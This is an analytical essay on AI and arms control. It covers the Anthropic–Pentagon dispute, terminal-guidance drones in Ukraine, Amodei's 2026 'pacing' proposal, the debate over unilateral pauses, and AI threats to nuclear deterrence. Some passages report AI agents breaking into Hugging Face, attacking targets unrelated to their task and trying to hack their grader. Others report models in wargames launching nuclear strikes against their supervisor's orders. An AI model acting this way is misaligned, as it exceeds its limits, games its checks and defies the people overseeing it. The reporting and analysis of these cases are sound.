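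The case tests the exposure argument in much the same way as Maven. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and the rival company OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. By Hegseth's account, one company's refusal did not leave the country short of AI. The refusal probably did little to prevent autonomous weapons either, which was Drexler's objection to personal restraint. The Pentagon's spokesman had already said in February that it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. It is therefore hard to name a weapon that Anthropic's terms kept from the armed forces, though the terms might have mattered if the policy changed.

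Most of the cost of refusing would have fallen on Anthropic, which estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue for the year by several billion dollars. The outcome could be different if one company were far ahead of the others, or if all of them refused together. But a government that can compel its companies to help, as Hegseth threatened to do, can still arm itself when they object on moral grounds.

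### What autonomy does under jamming

The war in Ukraine provides better evidence about the weapons themselves. Many of the small drones on both sides are "first-person-view" drones, which a pilot steers into a target using live video. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in February 2025 that tactical drones caused 60–70% of the damage to Russian equipment. They also estimated that 60–80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets.

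Jamming is one of the main reasons. It can cut the radio link between pilot and drone, and hills and buildings can block the link as the drone descends. Engineers on both sides have responded by adding terminal guidance, in which the pilot flies to within a few hundred metres of the target and marks it on the screen. A small computer on the drone then follows the marked shape from one video frame to the next and steers towards it, even if the link fails.

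The benefit depends on how often the link fails. Let j be the chance of losing it on the final approach, a the chance that a pilot with a working link hits the target, and b the chance that the software hits it alone. Then

hit rate = (1 − j) × a + j × b

Without guidance software, a drone that loses its link to the pilot never hits its target. In an invented example, drones hit 60% of the time when the link holds, but the link fails three times in four, so drones without the software hit 15% of the time overall. Software as good as the pilot would raise that rate to 60%. If the link failed only one time in ten, the same software would raise the rate from 54% to 60%, which might not justify its cost.

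Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance had raised drone hit rates from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, a unit would need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. This was not a controlled comparison, and soldiers may have used the guided drones against easier targets or with better pilots, but even half that gain would be hard for an army to ignore.

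But a person chooses the target of a drone with terminal guidance, so by the usual definition it is not an autonomous weapon. A rule against machines selecting targets would have left Ukraine with most of this benefit. It would have banned drones that search an area and attack whatever they recognise, which both sides have tried but seem to use much less.

Armies can also get around jamming with drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's signals without radio. Russia began using large numbers of them in 2024. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag, but it keeps a human in control until impact. Fibre-optic drones are a partial substitute for autonomy, much as York thought a large fission bomb could stand in for the hydrogen bomb.

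Ukraine was making its own fibre-optic drones within months. Autonomy has spread similarly. Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, reportedly gained automatic targeting, and Ukraine deployed its Saker Scout in 2023. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and choose targets by itself. It ran on an American-designed Nvidia processor, despite export controls.

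A side that lags in this way loses lives and equipment, but neither side has won through a few months' lead in drones. The doubling times in Drexler's argument about nanotechnology do not apply to drones, because factories still have to make each one from motors, batteries and chips.

### A ban on use and a ban on development

China said in 2018 that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development. It also defined these very narrowly, as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn beyond human expectations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that such thresholds exclude most of the systems armies have or will soon have. China could have accepted such a ban without giving up much.

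It is useful to distinguish a ban on using autonomous weapons from a ban on developing them. A country that bans only their use can keep designing and testing them and learning how to defend against them. If a rival breaks the rule, that country can respond in weeks with a software update, provided it already has suitable drones. A country that bans development would first have to collect data, train models and find out what fails in combat. Nixon made a similar distinction when he gave up germ weapons but kept defensive research.

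A ban on use is also hard to trust because it is easy to reverse. Two drones with identical hardware may differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval. Arms inspectors once faced a similar problem with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside although a treaty banned only the SS-20. The inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. No instrument can measure from outside what a drone's software will do, and an army could change the software after the inspectors leave.

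A ban on use is therefore safest for a country that can withstand some cheating. The United States, Britain and France could still threaten an attacker with aircraft, missiles and nuclear weapons, none of which depends on letting a drone choose its own targets. Estonia and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons and rely more on deterrence by denial. If jamming cut the links to most of their drones, an invader might be more likely to succeed quickly. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, which began in 2023, aimed to field thousands of autonomous drones partly to offset China's larger numbers. Conditional restraint makes more sense than a permanent ban for countries that rely more on denial. They could keep the software tested and ready, but use it only if the enemy uses its own.

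### Speed and miscalculation

Some researchers think autonomy itself makes deterrence less reliable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an autonomous patrol on a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. The formula for deterrence used so far doesn't cover this case, because it describes a leader who weighs whether to attack, and a threat of retaliation can't deter a war that nobody decides to start.

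A small error rate can add up. If each of n encounters has an independent chance e of an unjustified shot, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − e)^n

If autonomous weapons fired by mistake in 1 of every 10,000 encounters and had 1,000 encounters a year, both invented figures, the chance of at least one mistaken shot would be about 10% a year. Most such shots would not start a war. But machines that run the same software may all make the same mistake at once, and their opponents' machines may fire back before any officer understands what has happened.

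Automated weapons have already killed people by mistake. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. There was no retaliation because both aircraft were friendly. In a wargame that RAND reported on in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems did lead to escalation that the players had not intended, though a game cannot show how often this would happen in a real conflict.

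Fujimoto and Benz also cite experiments in which language models played national leaders. In a 2024 study, all five models tested tended to escalate, and most occasionally took violent or even nuclear action. In a 2025 study of twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These results are a good reason to keep such models away from decisions about war. But they are weak evidence about a drone that tracks a tank by camera, and the models tested are now old.

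The war in Ukraine can't settle the matter, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting when they began to use these drones. In a crisis, machines may even help prevent a war. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

The danger seems greatest where opposing forces meet in peacetime and where a machine's warning could lead to a nuclear launch. Governments could require human approval in both situations and still use terminal guidance in a war. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement included no inspections, but it didn't require either country to give up a weapon, and a leader who secretly handed that decision to a machine would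 mainly endanger his own country.

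## Slowing frontier AI alone: the debate of 2026

Rules about autonomous weapons limit what armies do with AI, but not how capable the AI becomes. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Much like Drexler, he believes that authoritarian states must not get ahead, but he thought the democracies could slow down without losing their lead. Some of his critics thought this would help China, and others thought he should have gone much further.

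### Amodei's proposal

On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post had 170 million views by the time the economics writer Noah Smith reproduced it in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who also worked at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

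Amodei published his essay four days later and gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

Amodei was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

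He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

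Anthropic committed to letting in the evaluators whatever other companies did, but the limits on speed depended on others joining. Amodei called his policy "pacing", meaning deliberately running frontier development below its maximum speed without stopping it. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

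### What Anthropic did by itself

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further at the end of November. He still rejected stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He asked for laws to slow progress and to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

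Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version of this wait. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, it also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data.

These steps are small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated their effects with a computer model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the leading company kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later and become able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Postponing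 one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated this delay.

The estimates are medians from wide ranges, but even if they are several times too low, Anthropic has hardly exposed the United States to danger. It hasn't gained much time for safety research either. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, which suggests investors didn't think the company was giving up much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

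### Rivals, officials and critics

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, both responded favourably to the first essay. They were Anthropic's competitors, but a limit on every company harms each one less than a limit on that company alone.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial competition made AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had an obvious interest in rules that would keep every company in its current position. That interest is a good reason to let governments and outside evaluators set the pace, but it doesn't show whether a slower pace would be safe.

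The American government's response was mixed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House began setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But President Trump had posted repeatedly about winning in the week after Amodei's essay. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump.

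Others thought Amodei was too hostile to China. He told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", and Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused him of agitating for an AI cold war. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader objected that Amodei had called China a "grave danger" and "militarily existential" while asking it to negotiate. The reader cited a study which found that describing an adversary negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. The study was about the public, so it may not apply to Xi.

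Smith thought people needed to alarm China's leaders about AI as well. Some may be alarmed already. In November Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in an essay on global AI governance that frontier models showed signs of escaping human constraints. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have their own reason to slow down, but they may also decide not to leave such models to the Americans.

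Some American politicians want much more than pacing. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which had not become law by early December. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). This is the closest modern equivalent to what Drexler called local suppression, because Congress can ban research in the United States but not in China. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That would expose the country less, since American companies could keep using their models and improving them in other ways.

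### Four ways to hold back

People who argue about a "pause" often have different plans in mind. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter explains that the United States and China would both pause, but an opponent keeps asking what happens when China races ahead. The supporter also points out that a pause on training new models would let people keep using existing ones. A country could therefore pause AI development without giving up the AI it has.

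When one leader acts before its rivals have agreed to anything, it has at least four options:

| Plan | What the leader does | What happens if rivals carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping outright | Ends frontier development, with no plan to resume | They overtake it and keep going |
| Conditional pause | Stops, then resumes if nobody follows | Its lead shrinks while it waits |
| Pacing | Continues below full speed | Its lead may shrink, hold or grow |
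| Building a lead to spend later | Races now, then stops near the most dangerous stage | It resumes or releases its AI just before they catch up |

Drexler's charge of disarmament fits the first plan best. A conditional pause is risky mainly if it lasts too long. Pacing, which Drexler's own plan for the democracies resembled, is risky only if the leader slows down by more than its advantages allow.

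### The dispute over stopping alone

In *Against SURA*, published at the end of October, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) attacked the first plan and defended the last one as a fallback. He used SURA to mean "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Under it, companies that care about alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) must stop, their employees must quit, and countries should restrict AI whether or not China does. He thought this left no plan in case the race continued.

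Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a worldwide pause, preferably lasting decades. If that fails, he wants Plan C, in which the most careful companies get as far ahead as they can and then pause together. They would "burn the lead" by spending that time on alignment research, then release a superintelligent AI just before less careful companies could. Pausing late would let them study almost superintelligent AI, which may teach them more about the dangerous kind. He admits that the plan is dangerous but cannot think of a better one if there is no global pause.

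Decker (2026) agreed in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. He argued that precautions are costly, so companies need a lead and some market power to afford them. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. This is Drexler's first premise applied to companies instead of countries, since appeals to conscience influence only those who have one.

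In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied that Alexander had argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving described a company that announces it has stopped its frontier training and moves the staff to alignment and product work. It can define the pause to suit its own teams and improve the definition with others later. If others don't pause in response, the company resumes training. It loses some of its lead under this plan, but not all of its future influence.

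Irving also disagreed with Alexander about how easy such promises are to get. A company that promises to pause if others do must judge whether its rivals are really pausing, and Irving doubted that companies would act on such ambiguous evidence. An unconditional pause is simpler to carry out, so even a company willing to pause unconditionally might find a conditional promise harder to make.

In York's alternative history of the hydrogen bomb, the Americans would have known to resume work when they detected fallout from a Soviet test, but training an AI model produces no fallout. Embedded evaluators could confirm that an American company such as OpenAI had stopped a training run. Nobody has proposed an equally easy way to find out what a Chinese laboratory is doing.

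Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, thought Alexander had exaggerated the conflict between the plans. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) began with the rule that if you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, "maybe stop doing that". He accepted that a worldwide pause probably won't happen and that much of the hope therefore lies in Plan C. He thought extreme forms of SURA could damage that hope, but he expected reasonable forms to help even Plan C on balance, partly because resignations raise the alarm.

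Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to Plan C on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He wrote that Plan C and the views of a jingoistic technology entrepreneur "amount to basically the exact same thing". In both cases, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up to be first. Buterin prefers rules that would still work well if everyone followed them. A Chinese company that also thinks itself the most trustworthy can use Plan C to justify racing just as easily.

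*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander compared SURA to nuclear disarmament. He would like a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think any country should give up all of its own while its enemies keep theirs. The comparison is unfair to most of the people who want to stop. A country that scraps its nuclear weapons loses a deterrent it already has, whereas a company that stops training keeps its existing models, and its country keeps its armed forces. Truman's 1950 decision about the hydrogen bomb is a closer comparison, since the United States could have gone without it and kept its atomic bombs.

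Pace objected for a different reason. In one of his analogies, a country races to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, and another country does the same to stop it. Firing more than 100 of the weapons would kill everyone, including whoever fired them. He thinks a government that could stop both countries should not reward the second for its good intentions.

I think Pace's analogy identifies the main disagreement.

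Drexler's argument works only if advanced machines obey whoever builds them. If nobody could control a superintelligent AI, a country would lose no deterrent by choosing not to build one. A rival's AI would still endanger it, but having its own would not protect it.

### What more computing power is worth

Amodei wanted an extra year or two, but American models are not that far ahead of China's. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the American lead in research at only a few months. But Parrack argues that the American advantage in compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, matters more.

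| Estimate | What it compares | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| About 9 to 1 | All American AI compute with all Chinese AI compute | China not getting many more chips, by any route |
| About 3.5 to 1 | One leading American laboratory with a Chinese counterpart | China not pooling its compute in one project |
| About 1.9 to 1 | The research speed of those two laboratories | Equally capable models, and a guess about how much extra compute helps |

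Research speed rises more slowly than compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack's figures imply that speed grows roughly with the square root of compute:

3.5^0.5 ≈ 1.9

If the exponent were 0.3 instead, the American laboratory would be only about 1.5 times as fast. The difference in speed would also depend on whether each country pools its compute. Suppose four American laboratories share their country's compute equally and China puts all of its compute into one project. Each American laboratory would then have 9/4, or 2.25, times as much compute as the Chinese project, and would work about 1.5 times as fast.

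If the 1.9 figure is right, American companies could slow to about 53% of full speed (1/1.9) and keep their lead over China. A year's progress at full speed would then take about 23 months, which would give Amodei most of his extra year. The companies would need only about 29% of their present research compute (1/3.5) and could use the rest for safety and security. With twice the compute of their Chinese counterparts, they would work about 1.4 times as fast and extend their lead.

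A country that works 1.9 times as fast as its rival should gain almost 11 months on it every year, but the American lead is only a few months. Perhaps the advantage is recent, or Chinese researchers use their chips better or copy a good deal from the Americans. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI does more of the research. That may be true, but a government would be unwise to rely on the full 1.9 times advantage before its lead has started to grow.

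The advantage in using AI is more straightforward. With equally good models and nine times the compute, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including ones that defend computer networks. Parrack adds that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over:

(9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 17

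This treats the United States as a single programme. If three American companies each matched the Chinese effort, the ratio would be 15. Both ratios are large, but companies with paying customers own most of that compute, and the government would have to obtain it before using it for defence.

Racing can also be slower than it looks. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved towards them. A company that works at full speed for ten months and then loses two makes the same progress in a year as one that works steadily at 83% of full speed.

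### How a pause changes the lead

Suppose that the leader is four months ahead, meaning that its rival would need four months to match what the leader has today. That is an invented figure, but it fits Parrack's estimate. If the rival does all its own research, each month of pause costs the leader one month of lead:

lead after the pause = lead before it − length of the pause

The lead changes differently if the rival also copies the leader, for example through distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one. Suppose the rival makes half a month's progress each month by itself and also copies one-eighth of the remaining gap. With a four-month gap, copying adds another half month, so the lead stays at four months if nobody pauses. If the leader pauses, the gap shrinks and the rival has less to copy each month.

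| Length of pause | Lead if the rival works independently | Lead if the rival partly copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 1.4 months |
| 6 months | 2 months behind | 0.4 months behind |
| 12 months | 8 months behind | 3.4 months behind |

The two cases differ more after the pause. Suppose the leader resumes at its old speed after three months. An equally fast independent rival stays one month behind. A copying rival falls back again, to 2.8 months behind after half a year and 3.5 after a year, because it can't copy work the leader has just begun. If the leader really is 1.9 times as fast as an independent rival, it can win back the three lost months in a little over three months.

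A short conditional pause seems unlikely to lose too much ground to China, particularly if Chinese companies copy a lot. A year-long pause seems too risky unless China slows down too. Copying reduces the ground lost during a pause, but it also makes Plan C harder because it stops the leader from building up much of a lead to use. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead to use when the time comes. This is because its nearest rivals are other American companies, and a few months' lead over China does not slow them down.

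The timing of the pause also matters. Under the doubling formula from the nanotechnology arms race, a four-month lead gives a capability advantage of 1.26 to 1 if capability doubles every year, but 16 to 1 if it doubles every month. Recursive self-improvement could move AI from yearly towards monthly doubling. Falling two months behind would then be a nuisance early on and possibly a disaster later, which is an argument for pausing early. Alexander could reply that researchers learn less from early models.

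Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seems determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they must to stay ahead. They think making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so they consider a pause by one country useful mainly as a way to get an agreement.

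### Stolen models and export controls

All these calculations assume that the leader can keep its models to itself. The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the model. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much of it overnight through theft, distillation or copying research secrets. He notes that the leading companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state.

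If a foreign state had a 3% chance each month of stealing the leader's best model, an invented figure, it would have a 31% chance of doing so within a year. A successful theft would erase the lead in models even if the leader never paused. The race may make theft more likely, because security work takes time and slows researchers down. A company that slows down can use some of the extra time to secure its model weights.

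Stealing a model doesn't give the thief any chips, though. With one-ninth of the compute, China could run only about one-ninth as many copies of a stolen model and would have less compute to improve it. Export controls on chips therefore protect the part of the lead that is hardest to steal. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that of the factors under American control that could let China close the gap, the most significant was access to advanced chips and the tools to make them.

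According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei supports three bills to tighten export controls: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. As first introduced, AI Overwatch would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, and Chip Security would require exported chips to reveal their location. A government that tightens export controls while slowing its own companies also holds back its rival, without the rival's agreement. This makes slowing down safer for the United States, but it gives China more reason to build its own chip industry and to distrust an American proposal to slow down together.

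The government can also reverse the controls. Within a week of Chhabra's testimony, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200 chips, which were more powerful than any it could then export to China. Like a pause, selling chips can shrink an American lead, but it doesn't gain any time for safety research.

### How bad a Chinese lead would be

The best case against slowing down is that the democracies have a large advantage that they could lose. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must stay ahead in AI because the countries that lead can shape the rules for it. The democracies have a substantial lead in compute, and their main task is to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The secret Soviet germ weapons programme gives this argument some support, and software is easier to hide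 than anthrax factories.

But this is a stronger argument against giving away chips or weights than against pacing, and Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Factories, energy, engineers and alliances also matter in a war. If AI became powerful enough to make these irrelevant, it isn't clear why the United States should expect to control it.

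A country that considers slowing down has to weigh the two dangers against each other. Suppose that pacing lowers the chance of losing control of AI by a, and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by b. Pacing is then worthwhile if

a × (harm from losing control) > b × (harm from a Chinese lead)

To use invented figures, if pacing cuts the chance of losing control from 10% to 7% but raises the chance of a Chinese lead from 10% to 20%, it is worthwhile only if a Chinese lead would be less than 30% as bad as losing control. Parrack thinks the increase in the chance of a Chinese lead would be small because of the compute advantage. Lifland thinks the reduction in the chance of losing control would also be small unless the slowdown lasts for years, so he wants an agreement with China.

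Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. That fits the inequality, because b can be close to zero if China also slows down. It doesn't follow that the United States should stop alone and hope China does the same.

The harm from a Chinese lead is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. People who expect a superintelligent AI to obey the Chinese government and overcome any resistance will estimate that the harm is very high. The harm would be much lower if American nuclear weapons could still deter a China with far better AI.

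## Whether nuclear weapons would deter a state with much stronger AI

A nuclear-armed country that slowed down its work on frontier AI would keep its missiles, submarines and bombers, along with the AI it already had. Similarly, the United States would still have had its atomic arsenal in the 1950s if it hadn't built the hydrogen bomb. But very advanced AI might help a rival find submarines and break into command networks, which a hydrogen bomb can't do.

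In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that superintelligent AI would necessarily bring the decisive strategic advantage, or lasting dominance over every other state, that some people expect. They argue that the leading state would first have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a level it could accept.

A state with a decisive advantage can still suffer heavy losses when it uses that advantage. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming strategic advantage", which would let a state get what it wanted with almost no losses. A state that expected to win a war but lose two cities might reasonably decide not to fight.

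### What a disarming attack requires

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could make it possible to disarm a nuclear power. The attacker would have to do all of the following at nearly the same time:

- stop the victim from launching its missiles while the attack is still on its way
- find and destroy every submarine that carries nuclear missiles
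- find and destroy every mobile launcher, a large truck that carries a missile
- destroy every missile silo, which usually takes an almost direct hit
- intercept the missiles that survive
- overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

How hard it would be to disarm a nuclear state depends on the state. Britain has only submarines. Russia and China also have mobile launchers on land, which the United States doesn't. Most writing on the subject is about whether the United States could disarm China or Russia. If the United States is the country holding back on AI, it matters more whether China could find American submarines.

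China would also have to destroy about 400 American missiles in silos. That would take about 800 warheads at two per silo, and outside researchers estimated that China had roughly 600 in total in 2025. The United States would probably notice China building enough warheads for such an attack.

### Submarines and mobile launchers

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that nuclear deterrence would probably survive AI. They explained their reasons in more detail on the 80,000 Hours podcast, including the difficulty of finding submarines. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for them. Only low-frequency sound travels far, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another.

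AI could help find submarines by combining weak signals that human analysts would miss. A steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and a moving submarine may leave a faint wake that radar satellites can detect. Pimpale expects AI to make large fleets of such satellites affordable. He would also use satellites with lasers, which might detect a submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather. But satellites would detect a submarine only now and then, so underwater drones would have to follow it. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), the former American arms negotiator Rose Gottemoeller warned that new sensors and data analysis might expose both submarines and mobile missiles, leaving states unable to guarantee that they could retaliate.

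Submarine crews could respond by jamming sensors or using decoys that play recordings of a submarine. The attacker would need enormous numbers of drones, and some would have to operate in waters that the defender patrols. Winter-Levy cited research by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. That forecast could be wrong if AI greatly speeds up research on sensors.

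The United States tracked Soviet submarines quite well for part of the Cold War. They were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps, such as the one between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, the US Navy could not have destroyed them all at once. American submarines can sail straight into the open ocean, so China would find it harder to track and destroy them.

Mobile launchers seem more vulnerable. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives its rivals good pictures for training an AI model. An attacker that narrows down a launcher's position needs fewer warheads to destroy it. But the defender can build decoys, hang netting over roads or drive the launchers faster. In a crisis it could also attack the satellites. Some of these measures are cheap, and they don't require AI as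 good as the attacker's.

### How many warheads get through

Missile defence has to intercept any missiles that the first attack fails to destroy. A long-range missile travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and can reach its target in under 30 minutes. It may release decoys that look like warheads. According to Winter-Levy, the United States was considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's.

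If a country has N warheads, an attacker destroys a share f of them before launch and intercepts a share g of the rest, the number that get through is

N × (1 − f) × (1 − g)

For a country with 1,000 warheads, this gives:

| Share destroyed before launch | No interception | 50% intercepted | 90% intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

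Even in the bottom right corner, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one warhead gets through, if each warhead's fate is independent of the others. The averages can also mislead, because warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together. Suppose the 1,000 warheads are on ten submarines, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average 10 warheads survive, but there is a 90% chance that none do and a 10% chance that at least 100 do.

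Pimpale replies that the attacker could afford much better defences. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so it costs more to defend than to attack. If AI reduced the price of the interceptor to $100,000, defence would be cheaper. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by about a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, mostly by automating engineering and office work.

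These figures don't quite support his conclusion. A tenfold cut would reduce the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut. In the accounts of two American rocket companies that Pimpale examined, research and development made up 28–48% of spending and overheads 21–22%. Removing both would leave 31–51% of the cost. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale does expect these, but they would take longer to affect the number of interceptors.

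An attacker with cheap missile interceptors would still have to stop other ways of delivering a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles, and a country might smuggle a weapon across a border.

### Hacking the command system

An attacker wouldn't need to find every missile if it could stop the orders to launch them. Winter-Levy thought hacking was the most plausible way for AI to help stop those orders, but also the hardest to assess, since AI can help defenders as well as attackers. Warning systems let a country launch before an attack lands. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack them outright, but he takes the software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model has found as a sign that AI could confuse the systems or make leaders trust them less.

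Delaney points out that governments can "air-gap" nuclear command systems, or physically separate them from other networks. A model that can break into an ordinary company's network might not be able to reach them.

Malware can cross an air gap. Around 2009 the Stuxnet program, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, got into an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, probably on USB sticks, and wrecked about a thousand centrifuges. But Stuxnet had months to do its damage, whereas an attack on a nuclear command system would have to work everywhere within minutes. The attacker also could not rehearse it on the real network without risking discovery and perhaps a war.

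The American nuclear command system has more than 150 components, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Even cutting off the leaders may not prevent retaliation. Each British nuclear-armed submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to launch missiles if the leadership appeared to have been killed.

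Hacking is therefore more likely to help the attacker by delaying the victim's response. If it kept the victim's leaders confused for half an hour, the attacker would have more time to destroy silos and launchers, but submarines at sea could still retaliate afterwards.

### Trusting a plan that nobody can test

The political scientist James Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to end mutual nuclear vulnerability. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, he argues that a disarming attack is too complex, that nobody can test it under real conditions, and that the defender has too many ways to respond. Lalwani made a similar point by imagining an adviser who tells the president that an AI system knows where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to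 risk American cities on the system being right, including about which apparent weapons were decoys.

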